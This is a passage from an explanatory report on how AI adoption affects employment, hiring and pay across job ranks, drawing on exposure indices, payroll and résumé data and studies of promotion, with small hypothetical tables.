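In the survey, managers were more than twice as likely as office support workers to use AI, but in the Claude data they seem to use it less. Management's share of consumer use is 0.61 times its share of the workforce, compared with 0.80 for office support. The gap is wider for business use, where the ratios are 0.48 and 1.49. The two sources could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether managerial or clerical work is more exposed to AI in practice.

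Several things could explain this. The survey counted people, including those who used AI once in the month, whereas the Claude records count conversations and automated requests. A firm that processes thousands of invoices with AI therefore adds a great deal to office support's share, even if no clerk uses the software. Managers may also prefer other companies' products. Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, heavy use by programmers lowers every other group's share, even if those groups use Claude as much as before.

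Matching conversations to tasks adds another distortion. Yin and Ogut cite survey research by Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are matched to editing documents, although only 1.6 per cent of workers have occupations that list this task. Many of those users must have other jobs. A manager's request for help with a report may be counted as an editor's work, which would make managers look less exposed. Microsoft's broader categories can have the opposite effect.

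Yin and Ogut correct for the mix of users by dividing an occupation's score by the ratio of its platform share to its workforce share. This correction changes the top of Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure ranking from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Office clerks rise 132 places. The corrected ranking fits the claim about clerks much better than the original does.

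However, the correction also favours large occupations. If the original score were an occupation's share of conversations, dividing by the ratio would leave its share of the workforce, which contains no information about AI. Office clerks and cashiers are among the largest occupations in the country, so their size may explain part of their rise. The corrected ranking is better at showing where many exposed workers are than how exposed each one is.

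The mix of users also changes quickly. Between the first and fifth releases of the Claude data, 14 months apart, 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this movement to new products that attracted different users, such as the programming tool Claude Code. A manager's relative exposure can therefore change when Anthropic releases a product for programmers.

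The version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use has the same weakness. More than 92 per cent of the tasks had no recorded use, so the fitting procedure gave about half the total weight to the most cautious of the seven language models. Compared with the older ratings, the fitted version halves the estimated exposure of the lowest-paid group but reduces that of the highest-paid group by only a sixth. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do.

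### Rank within the same firm and occupation

An occupation's score is the same for its most junior and most senior members. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, looked for differences between them by counting mentions of AI in more than 12 million anonymous reviews of American employers on Glassdoor. They placed each reviewer on a seven-level scale from entry level to senior executive. The scale accounts for job title, career history, tenure and type of employer.

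Senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior ones, even within the same firm, occupation and year. Before Keum and Wang limited the comparison to people in the same firm, each step up in seniority went with 45 to 116 per cent more mentions, relative to the average. Comparing people in the same firm roughly halved the difference between levels and reduced the association between mentions and occupational exposure by more than three quarters. Rank therefore predicted who mentioned AI at least as well as occupational exposure did.

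Senior employees also wrote about AI more favourably. The gap between senior and junior reviewers in mentions of AI was more than twice as large among an employer's good points as among its bad points. Senior reviewers tended to connect AI with business strategy and innovation, and junior reviewers with careers and skills. Keum and Wang suggest that authority explains this, because senior people help to decide which work AI takes over. For example, a personnel director can introduce software that screens applications, while the specialist who used to screen them has to adapt to it.

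These differences reflect what people chose to write, and they do not show that senior employees are less exposed to automation or even that they use AI more. Someone who uses AI every day may find it too ordinary to mention. Even in 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of reviews mentioned AI. People also choose whether to post a review, although Keum and Wang found no sign that the seniority of reviewers had changed as AI spread.

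The comparison within occupations is also closer to seniority than to a move into management. Keum and Wang used job titles to identify occupations, and a personnel specialist and a personnel manager have different occupational codes, so their strictest comparison would seldom include both. More often, it would be between a junior specialist and a senior one. Keum and Wang acknowledge that these two specialists may also do different tasks, so the study cannot separate the effect of authority from the effect of doing different work.

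One exposure study dealt with inflated titles better than most. As a check, it used LinkedIn career histories to rank titles by how long people typically take to reach them. If most people become an "associate director" within two years, the title probably does not mark a senior post. The main result held with alternative measures of rank.

### A comparison that would isolate rank

To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would need to compare people in the same firm and line of work, as Keum and Wang did, but measure their tasks instead of their opinions. They would record how a group of specialists spend their hours before and after some of them become managers. They would count someone as a manager only if she had at least one power such as appointing people, dismissing them or setting a budget, whatever her title.

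This invented example follows one personnel specialist through a promotion. Raters would score every task once, and the same scores would apply before and after she is promoted, so any change in her exposure would come from how she spends her time.

| Task | Score | Time as specialist | Time as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading applications | 0.7 | 50% | 10% |
| Writing letters and reports | 0.6 | 30% | 30% |
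| Settling disputes | 0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| Exposure of the job | | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Her exposure falls by 0.20 because she now handles disputes instead of applications. If her new job consisted mainly of writing reports, her exposure would hardly fall. The researchers should repeat the calculation with *d* at 0, 0.5 and 1, since the result may depend on how many of her new tasks need further software.

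Raters should not know whose tasks they are scoring. To test whether job titles affect the scores, half of the raters could see the title and half could see only a detailed description of the task. If "settling a dispute over holiday dates" scored lower for a manager than for a specialist, the difference would reflect the raters' beliefs about managers. None of the exposure indices has such a safeguard, and the ILO's survey asked managers to rate managers' tasks.

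The analysis should control only for what was settled before the promotion, such as education, experience and earlier tasks. It should not control for pay, physical work, computer use or influence over decisions, because a promotion changes them. Employers also choose whom to promote, so the most useful comparison group would be candidates who narrowly missed the same post.

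## Employment, hiring and pay by rank

Studies of employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 compare occupations, age groups or grades rather than following people through a promotion, and each comparison covers only part of what people mean by rank. In the United States, clerical jobs have declined while management jobs have grown, consistent with the claim that moving up reduces exposure to automation. But many professional groups have grown too, and the losses most clearly linked to AI exposure are among workers in their early twenties. Pay has changed much less than employment.

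### Clerks, professionals and managers

Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, compared the growth of American occupations in 2015–19 and 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic years. He used a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.1 million workplaces, whose 2025 figures came out in May 2026. An occupation can shrink because its industries are shrinking, so he measured each occupation against the average growth of its industries. The table shows growth relative to the average job after this adjustment, in per cent a year.

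| Occupational group | 2015–19 | 2023–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7 | +5.5 | +0.8 |
| Life scientists | +2.0 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Business operations specialists | +4.3 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Office supervisors | +1.2 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 | −5.2 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 | +3.4 |

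The US classification puts personnel managers in the first of these groups, personnel specialists among business operations specialists, and personnel clerks among information and record clerks. In 2023–25 the managers' group grew fastest of the three and the clerks' group slowest, as the claim predicts. But the managers' group was already the fastest-growing in the table in 2015–19, so its lead is not evidence that AI spared managers. The change in growth between the two periods is a better test, and by that measure life scientists and engineers gained more than the managers' group.

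Growth among personnel specialists slowed much more than in their group, from 6.6 to 1.6 per cent a year. The drop of 5.0 points was almost as large as the clerks' 5.2, and the specialists' growth stayed positive only because it started from a much higher rate. AI may not be the main reason for the slowdown, since recruiters have less to do whenever employers hire fewer people.

The first step up from clerical work gave little protection. Office supervisors score well below general office clerks on the ILO index, yet supervisors went from growth to decline while general office clerks hardly changed. Levanon attributes the decline to there being fewer clerks left to supervise. Models of knowledge hierarchies predict the same effect when AI takes over work below a manager.

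According to Autor and Thompson's figures, clerical work's share of American working hours had been falling for decades before 2022. The number of clerical workers need not have fallen, though, because total employment was growing. Customer service representatives, an occupation of 2.9 million people, grew by 3.2 per cent a year in 2015–19 and shrank by 4.2 per cent a year in 2023–25 on Levanon's industry-adjusted measure. For clerical work as a whole, the adjustment barely changed the recent decline, which was 5.0 per cent without it and 4.8 per cent with it.

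Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports an earlier calculation by Levanon that grouped jobs by industry. Employment in the main white-collar industries had fallen by 1.9 per cent since November 2022, while other private employment had grown by 4.1 per cent. Output in the white-collar industries kept rising. These industries employ people of every rank, so the total cannot show which ranks lost jobs, but the occupational figures suggest that they were mainly clerks.

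Levanon argues that jobs are vulnerable to automation when they are codifiable, meaning that an employer can specify the work completely and check the result. Codifiable jobs exist at different ranks. Employment of graphic designers and translators, both professional occupations, declined. In computing, employment of programmers, web developers and software testers declined, while employment of software developers grew by about 2 per cent a year and of data scientists by about 17 per cent. In these statistics, a programmer writes code to somebody else's specification, and a software developer designs the software. Some of the decline in programmers, however, occurred only because employers relabelled them as developers.

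This explanation is weak because it is easy to fit to the results afterwards. Secretaries are reputed to do a lot of codifiable work, yet they improved. Levanon suggests that computers had already taken over the codifiable part of their job, but concedes that he reached this interpretation after seeing the figures. A firmer test would score occupations for codifiability before looking at employment.

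He did run such a test on the existing exposure scores, and they failed it. Across 29 white-collar groups, growth had a correlation of +0.28 with the ability score of Felten, Raj and Seamans and +0.05 with the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Both correlations should be clearly negative if high exposure led to job losses. National survey data show a similar pattern. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) compared employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026 for the Pew Research Center. Estimated employment fell by about 2.6 per cent in occupations with an exposure score of zero and rose by 9.3 per cent in those with a score of 3.5.

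Nearly all of that growth went to men. In occupations with a score of 3.5, men's employment grew by 17.8 per cent and women's by 0.5 per cent. Clerical work may explain part of the difference, because it is highly exposed and women hold most clerical jobs.

Levanon's figures cover only about 46 per cent of American employment, because his method works only for occupations found in several industries. This leaves out most of health care and education, where the ILO index shows exposure rising with rank. The survey also pools three years of data, so the 2023–25 figures contain little from 2025, and BLS cautions against using it for comparisons over time. The evidence that employment follows the hierarchy comes mostly from offices, where exposure scores also fall with rank.

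### Age, grade and occupation

Other researchers have compared young workers with older ones, or junior posts with senior ones. These comparisons differ, though news reports often treat them as the same, and one person can rank high by age, lower by grade and lower still by occupation. The table classifies four imaginary employees of the personnel office.

| Employee | By age | By grade | By occupation |
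|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk aged 52 in an entry-level post | Experienced | Junior | Clerical |
| Specialist aged 24 in an associate post | Young | Senior | Professional |
| Specialist aged 45 in a junior post | Experienced | Junior | Professional |
| Manager aged 38 in a manager-level post | Experienced | Senior | Management |

The grades come from Revelio Labs, which sorts the jobs on people's online résumés into seven levels. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two levels as junior and everything from associate upwards as senior. Their senior group therefore includes many people who manage nobody. Revelio also calculates a person's level partly from age, so level and age overlap by design.

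Very few managers are under 26. If AI mainly leads firms to hire fewer inexperienced people, employment in management would hold up even if management work itself offered no protection from automation.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and tracks employment in each group by age.

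Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

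Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total. Employment across all ages grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 per cent overall. This helps explain how exposure can matter a great deal for young workers even though Levanon, who counted all ages together, found almost no relationship.

Employers reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. In a personnel office, this pattern would mean keeping current specialists but not replacing a trainee who leaves.

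Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI (automation) from those in which they mostly use it as an aid. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The association weakened steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 50. Greater use of AI as an aid was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

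These comparisons provide little direct evidence about rank, because the exposed groups mix clerical with professional occupations. Somewhat more direct evidence comes from occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree. In these occupations, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may give less protection to people without degrees. Many clerical occupations have few graduates, so a clerk may need more years of experience than a professional to get the same protection, or may never get it.

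Brynjolfsson and colleagues also scored occupations on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, and codified knowledge, which they can learn from books and courses. Employment of mid-career and older workers grew faster in occupations that need more tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. The tacit knowledge score counts activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts, which gives some support to the idea that relational work protects managers, but it also counts mechanical knowledge and on-the-job training.

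The payroll data may overstate the gap for the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the Census Bureau's national survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The sources differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did worse in the ADP sample but much better in the national survey. Like Levanon's findings, this one is best supported for office industries.

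### Junior and senior posts at firms that use AI

Researchers can avoid relying entirely on exposure scores by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not. As noted earlier, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that American adopters cut junior employment by about 9 per cent in six quarters. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one person to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7 per cent of the firms qualified, but they averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at the others.

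Senior employment had grown faster at the adopting firms than elsewhere since 2015, and the trend did not change after 2022, so AI does not seem to have increased these firms' demand for senior staff. Junior employment at the adopting firms fell by about 7 per cent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

Job advertisements support the view that a senior post protects people through its mix of tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model match 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to O*NET tasks. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI listed the tasks most exposed to it less often in junior advertisements. Relative to other firms, the fall was about 15 to 17 percentage points larger for the most exposed tasks than for the least exposed. Senior advertisements in the same occupations showed no such fall. For instance, an adopter might stop asking junior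 personnel specialists to summarise applications while still asking senior ones to advise on hiring. The estimate for juniors is only marginally significant on its own, but the contrast between the two grades is stronger.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, used the same kind of résumé data to compare large firms in the United States and the European Union from October 2022 to October 2025. Entry-level employment fell by 8.6 per cent in the United States and 8.1 per cent in the EU, and employment at the next level fell by 7.2 and 6.4 per cent. Employment of associates grew by 10.3 per cent in the United States and 17.2 per cent in the EU. Employment of managers and directors, who rank above associates, rose modestly through 2023 and then levelled off or fell slightly, so employment growth did not consistently increase with rank.

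In the United States, employment at the second-lowest grade fell 5.3 per cent more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, within the same firm and month. In the EU, it fell 4.0 per cent more. The researchers tried three exposure scores on a small set of American companies and kept the one that best sorted the job losses from smallest to largest, a score based partly on the tone of news coverage. This weakens the evidence, because a score chosen for matching job losses will tend to match them again in similar data. With the chosen score, losses in this grade ranged from 1.9 per cent in the least exposed fifth to 12.4 per cent in the most exposed, but with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues they ranged only from 5.4 to 9.2 per cent.

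In Europe, the more exposed occupations tended to gain employment share at the highest grade, but at the 300 largest American firms they tended to lose it at the higher grades. Bagnoli and colleagues suggest that institutions and the characteristics of firms may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the difference is a reason not to assume that seniority protects people everywhere.

In Denmark, the effect of AI adoption on employment depends on the size of the firm. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched an official survey of technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. For each firm that first reported using AI in 2023, they projected employment from its growth in 2021 and 2022, then compared actual employment with that projection. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11 per cent below projection, relative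 to similar firms that did not use AI.

The whole shortfall came from reduced hiring at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Across adopters, employment was 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others, with a sharper fall among young university graduates. Large adopters kept their total employment on trend but shifted it from exposed occupations to less exposed ones. A specialist at a large firm might therefore find fewer posts in her own occupation while the firm keeps growing.

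Other Nordic studies partly agree. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Swedish research by Lodefalk and colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 rose slightly. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours in Denmark. Bonin and colleagues argue that only firms that adopted AI early have had time to show a response.

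None of these studies can rule out that something else led firms both to adopt AI and to hire less. A small firm that expects a bad year may both buy software and freeze hiring. About half of the Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that AI had already replaced much of their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those expectations were too high, some junior jobs could return.

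### Exposure in a few tasks or in many

Two occupations with the same average exposure can have different prospects. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They used the résumés of the employees who built each firm's AI systems to identify what the firm used AI for, then compared those uses with the tasks of its other staff.

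They found that when an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years. When the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 per cent. An automated system for filing expenses, for example, takes over one task and leaves people more time for the rest. A customer service chatbot affects most of what a representative does, so the representative has less other work to turn to.

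The ILO index gives similar exposure scores to the tasks within many managerial jobs, including those of finance managers. Hampole and colleagues' results imply that finance managers would lose more employment than hotel managers, whose tasks have the same average exposure but more varied scores. However, the scores may be similar only because of how the managers' tasks are worded.

Within firms, employment in the exposed occupations near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3.1 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations. But firms that adopted AI grew faster, which created jobs, and after Hampole and colleagues allowed for this growth, these well-paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations did worst, losing nearly 2 per cent of their employment share over five years. These are largely professional fields,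 and Levanon's more recent figures show engineers accelerating, so the ranking of professions may have changed with the technology or the economy.

### Unemployment

Hiring can fall without unemployment rising. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic used a score called observed exposure, which is based on records of Claude use. They found that the difference in unemployment between the quarter of American workers with the highest scores and those with a score of zero had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

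Their data could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point relative to unexposed workers. If unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, as the American rate did in the recession of 2007–09, they would have seen it. The result therefore rules out large job losses up to early 2026, but not small ones. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* (2026) puts AI's effect on the national unemployment rate at 0.1 percentage points, well below the one-point threshold, and job losses from AI at about 16,000 a month.

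Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out new graduates looking for a first job, and some young people may go back to university instead of looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how often 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs. The rate in the most exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such decrease.

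Layoff figures from Israel point against the idea that moving up the hierarchy reduces exposure to automation. The business news site CTech cites a review by the national Employment Service in which academics and managers rose from about 33 per cent of people laid off in early 2022 to about 47 per cent in January 2026, while lower-skilled workers fell from 22 to 16 per cent. But a group's share of layoffs can rise because the group has grown or because other groups are losing fewer jobs. The figures also combine managers with graduates in other occupations, so they cannot show which of the two did worse.

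### Interest rates, technology hiring and outsourcing

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argue that the timing better fits the rise in American interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before the release. This is a serious objection to any study that treats late 2022 as the start of AI's effect.

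Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations, using a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. Adjusting for this barely changed the gap, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is more persuasive evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

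The pandemic also complicates the timing. By mid-2020, young workers in exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on those in less exposed ones, because office work could continue at home. They have since lost about 30 points. By November 2022 they had lost the 13 points gained during the pandemic. The other 17 points took them below their relative position before the pandemic, so a return to normal cannot explain the whole decline.

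Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023, but those cuts alone do not seem to explain the losses among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got nearly the same result when they left out computer occupations and only a slightly smaller one when they left out technology firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger still found a fall in junior employment when they compared firms within the same industries. However, other employers may also have hired too many people, and these tests would not detect that.

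Outsourcing is harder to rule out. A firm that moves its customer service abroad reduces clerical employment in its industry, just as installing a chatbot would, and Levanon acknowledges that his method cannot separate the two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at occupations that people cannot do from home, reasoning that such work is also hard to outsource. Young workers in the more exposed of these occupations, such as bank tellers and receptionists, also did worse. Outsourcing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could account for part of the decline in clerical work.

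Remote work may also make firms reluctant to hire beginners, who learn less when their colleagues work from home. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data and found that the link remained. They attribute the difference to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. Henseke and colleagues found that British job advertisements gave results closer to Lambert and Schindler's.

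Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers fell from about 18 to 9 percentage points. The data can't show which figure is closer to AI's true effect. The smaller one is closer if graduates' prospects worsened for unrelated reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of its effect.

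These rival explanations would affect the comparison between ranks even if AI had no effect. Firms that expect lower sales usually stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, and need fewer personnel specialists to recruit people. An ordinary slowdown in office hiring could therefore reduce employment among juniors and clerks but not managers.

### Pay

If AI were lowering demand for clerks and raising it for managers, managers' pay should eventually grow faster than clerks' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay by age or exposure. Because hiring fewer beginners can itself raise average pay, they looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure,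 and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. All of these differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

Bonin and colleagues also found no change in wages at Danish firms that adopted AI. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they may have adjusted by hiring less. Another possibility, based on Autor and Thompson's model, is that AI takes over expert tasks in some jobs and simple tasks in others, so the effects on average pay cancel out.

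In a working paper, Mireia Giné, José Azar and Javier Sanz-Espín reach a different conclusion from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They found that wages have declined in the American industries most exposed to AI, especially for junior employees, according to IESE (2025), the business school where two of them work. They tracked pay from 2022 to 2026 using BLS and Revelio data. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the records of a single payroll company.

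Lower pay for juniors would be consistent with the employment figures by age and grade, but it would not show that managers' pay has risen relative to professionals'. The payroll data are poorly suited to that comparison because they record base salary but not bonuses or shares, which usually make up a larger part of a senior manager's pay than of a specialist's or a clerk's.

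## Whether promotion protects the person promoted

Comparing managers with personnel specialists cannot show whether a specialist would be safer from automation if she were promoted, because people who are promoted already differ from their colleagues and may not do a typical manager's work. Several studies have followed individual workers through earlier changes involving computers, industrial robots and reorganisation, but they do not cover current AI. Some workers escaped routine jobs by moving up, but automation also reduced the chances of doing so.

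### Why comparing managers with specialists misleads

A hypothetical firm has 100 specialists. Twenty of them learn new software quickly and have a 5 per cent chance of losing their jobs over the next few years, while the other 80 have a 15 per cent chance. The firm promotes ten of the quick learners to manager, which does not change anyone's risk. The new managers' risk is still 5 per cent, and the 90 remaining specialists average about 14 per cent. Comparing the two groups would make it look as if promotion had cut the risk by nearly two thirds.

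Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel, in *Reducing automation risk through career mobility*, followed a 10 per cent sample of Swedish workers from 2005 to 2013 and recorded whether each moved to an occupation with a lower or higher automation risk, as scored by Frey and Osborne. Workers in large cities were more likely to get low-risk jobs, even after they adjusted for stable personal differences that the data did not record. The benefit went mostly to highly educated men born in Sweden, and came mainly from changing employers. Within a firm, a worker can move up only if the employer promotes her.

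The Swedish study measured the score of each worker's new occupation, not whether she kept her job. By that measure, a specialist becomes safer as soon as her occupational code changes to one with a lower score. This assumes that the lower score applies to her, which is part of what must be shown to establish that promotion protects workers.

A promoted worker's new job may differ from the usual description of the occupation. *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand* (Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder, 2026) links Danish firms' purchases of machinery to their job advertisements. Between 14 and 39 per cent of the change in the skills firms wanted came from new requirements within the same occupations. In advertisements for managers and professionals, automation raised the demand for soft skills by 8 percentage points. A new manager at a firm that has automated might therefore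 spend more time dealing with people than a standard task list suggests.

The first promotion could increase exposure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores occupations by how feasible it would be to train AI to do their tasks through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful results. The average score is 37.0 for entry-level jobs, 42.9 for mid-level jobs and 34.2 for executives. If a worker's exposure followed these averages, it would rise by about 6 points before it fell. But the averages don't track the same people before and after a promotion.

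### Workers who left routine jobs

*Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on individual moves. The researchers matched a survey of West German firms to the social security records of everyone who had worked there, covering 1993 to 2010. The survey asked whether, in the previous three years, a firm had delegated decisions, introduced teamwork, set up units with their own accounts, or restructured departments. Such changes often accompany new technology, so the researchers used the number of changes, from zero to four, to measure both technological and organizational change.

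The researchers compared workers who started in the same detailed occupation, and adjusted for age, region, industry, and how much each worker had earned and each firm had paid in earlier years. This removes some of the selection problem, because more capable workers usually earn more before they move.

About 2.9 per cent of workers in routine jobs had moved to abstract ones three years later, for example from warehouse work to a technician's job. Each organisational change raised that figure by 0.15 percentage points, so a firm that made all four would have added only 0.6 points. Each change also reduced the proportion still in routine jobs by about 0.22 points, although this estimate is imprecise. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the paper's result that 69 per cent of the workers who left routine jobs because of the changes moved up to abstract ones, but most routine workers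 stayed in routine jobs.

Three quarters of the additional moves took place within the same firm. The changes had no clear effect on routine workers' average earnings or their chances of being in work. Abstract jobs made up 45 per cent of employment in the sample, so most of these moves were probably not promotions into management. The study is better evidence about moves from routine work to technical or professional work than about promotion into management.

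Training seems to have helped. On average, 17.6 per cent of a firm's workers received further training, and each organisational change raised the share by 1.3 percentage points. Workers with an apprenticeship or a degree benefited more than those with neither. Moves into abstract jobs were also more common at firms that trained many apprentices or recognised a union. Battisti and colleagues suggest that such firms were better prepared to retrain their existing staff.

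Workers over 55 fared much worse. Each organisational change reduced their chance of still being in work three years later by about 1.3 percentage points. The effect was nearly the same for those in routine and abstract jobs, and a degree made little difference. Most of those who left work never returned. Retraining pays off less when someone is close to retirement, which may explain why a higher-ranked job did not protect this group.

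### When the next job up disappears

A worker can keep her job and her pay but lose the promotion she expected. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Career Values for Labor Markets*, measured this loss using the résumés of more than 18 million American workers. They define an occupation's career value as the pay that someone starting in it can expect over time, including pay from later jobs:

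career value = this year's pay + 0.85 × average career value of next year's occupations

The average is weighted by how often people move into each occupation or stay where they are. The factor of 0.85 gives later pay less weight. Suppose a specialist earns $60,000, a manager earns $90,000, and managers never change occupation. If a specialist has a 10 per cent chance of promotion each year, her job has a career value of about $472,000. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the career value falls to about $444,000, even though her current pay stays the same.

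Petrova and colleagues found that one more industrial robot per 1,000 workers reduced the average career value in an area by about $3,360, or 1.45 per cent. About a third of the loss came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, and most of the rest came from lower wages. An area's economic troubles could affect both careers and robot purchases, so they predicted local robot use from the area's industries in 1990 and the spread of robots in Europe. The losses were concentrated in areas with a lot of manufacturing.

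The part of the loss due to changed career paths was largest for workers with 11 to 20 years of experience, at about $2,100 per additional robot. It was about $500 for those with more than 20 years and close to zero for those with five years or less. This differs from the pattern since 2022, in which beginners have lost most.

Petrova and colleagues also looked at moves into and out of management. In areas with more robots, people with longer experience, general skills or software skills were more likely to be promoted, and those with specialised skills were less likely. Women in these areas were more likely than men to leave management, while graduates were somewhat less likely to leave than non-graduates. The study counts as demoted anyone who was a manager before 2006 but not from 2014 onwards, which may include people who left by choice. These estimates compare groups within the same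 area and don't show whether robots made managers' jobs less secure overall.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Think Your Job Is Safe From Robots?* applies the same reasoning to AI, which the study did not cover. If AI takes over the work of data analysts, a data entry clerk may keep her job but lose her usual route into management. Gregor Schubert, one of the researchers, notes that someone who never becomes a programmer is unlikely to become a manager of programmers.

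### Higher status without higher pay

Moving up an occupational scale does not necessarily make a worker better off. Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, used a national survey that followed the same people between 2014 and 2022. They measured occupational status on an index that ranged from 12 to 90 in their sample, and defined a sharp rise as ten points or more. Workers whose jobs were one standard deviation more routine were 1.58 times as likely to rise sharply, relative to staying at about the same level.

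Many routine workers began near the bottom of the index, where almost any change of occupation counts as a rise, so their upward moves do not mean that routine work was a good start to a career. When the researchers allowed the relationship to vary with education, the figure for a worker with average schooling fell to 1.16 and was only marginally significant.

Among people with similar education, age and other characteristics, workers also earned about 15 per cent less for each standard deviation increase in how routine their jobs were. Niño Zarazúa and Wang give the example of a factory worker who moves to a low-skilled service job, gaining status points but losing income. Their income estimate compares people in more and less routine jobs, so it does not show how pay changed for those who moved up. Both results are associations and may partly reflect other differences between workers.

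### What would have to be true of AI

The German findings depended on growth in the jobs people moved into. Between 1992 and 2010, the share of workers in routine occupations fell from 41.6 to 32.4 per cent, and the share in abstract occupations rose by almost as much. AI may not bring the same growth in abstract jobs, because it can do some abstract work and may reduce the number of managers a firm needs.

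The number of posts matters. For example, an office has 20 specialists and two managers. AI takes over the work of eight specialists, and one manager retires. That leaves 21 people, including all 20 specialists.

| | Firm fills the manager's post | Firm leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | 12 | 12 |
| Manager posts | 2 | 1 |
| Specialists promoted | 1 | 0 |
| People without a post | 7 | 8 |

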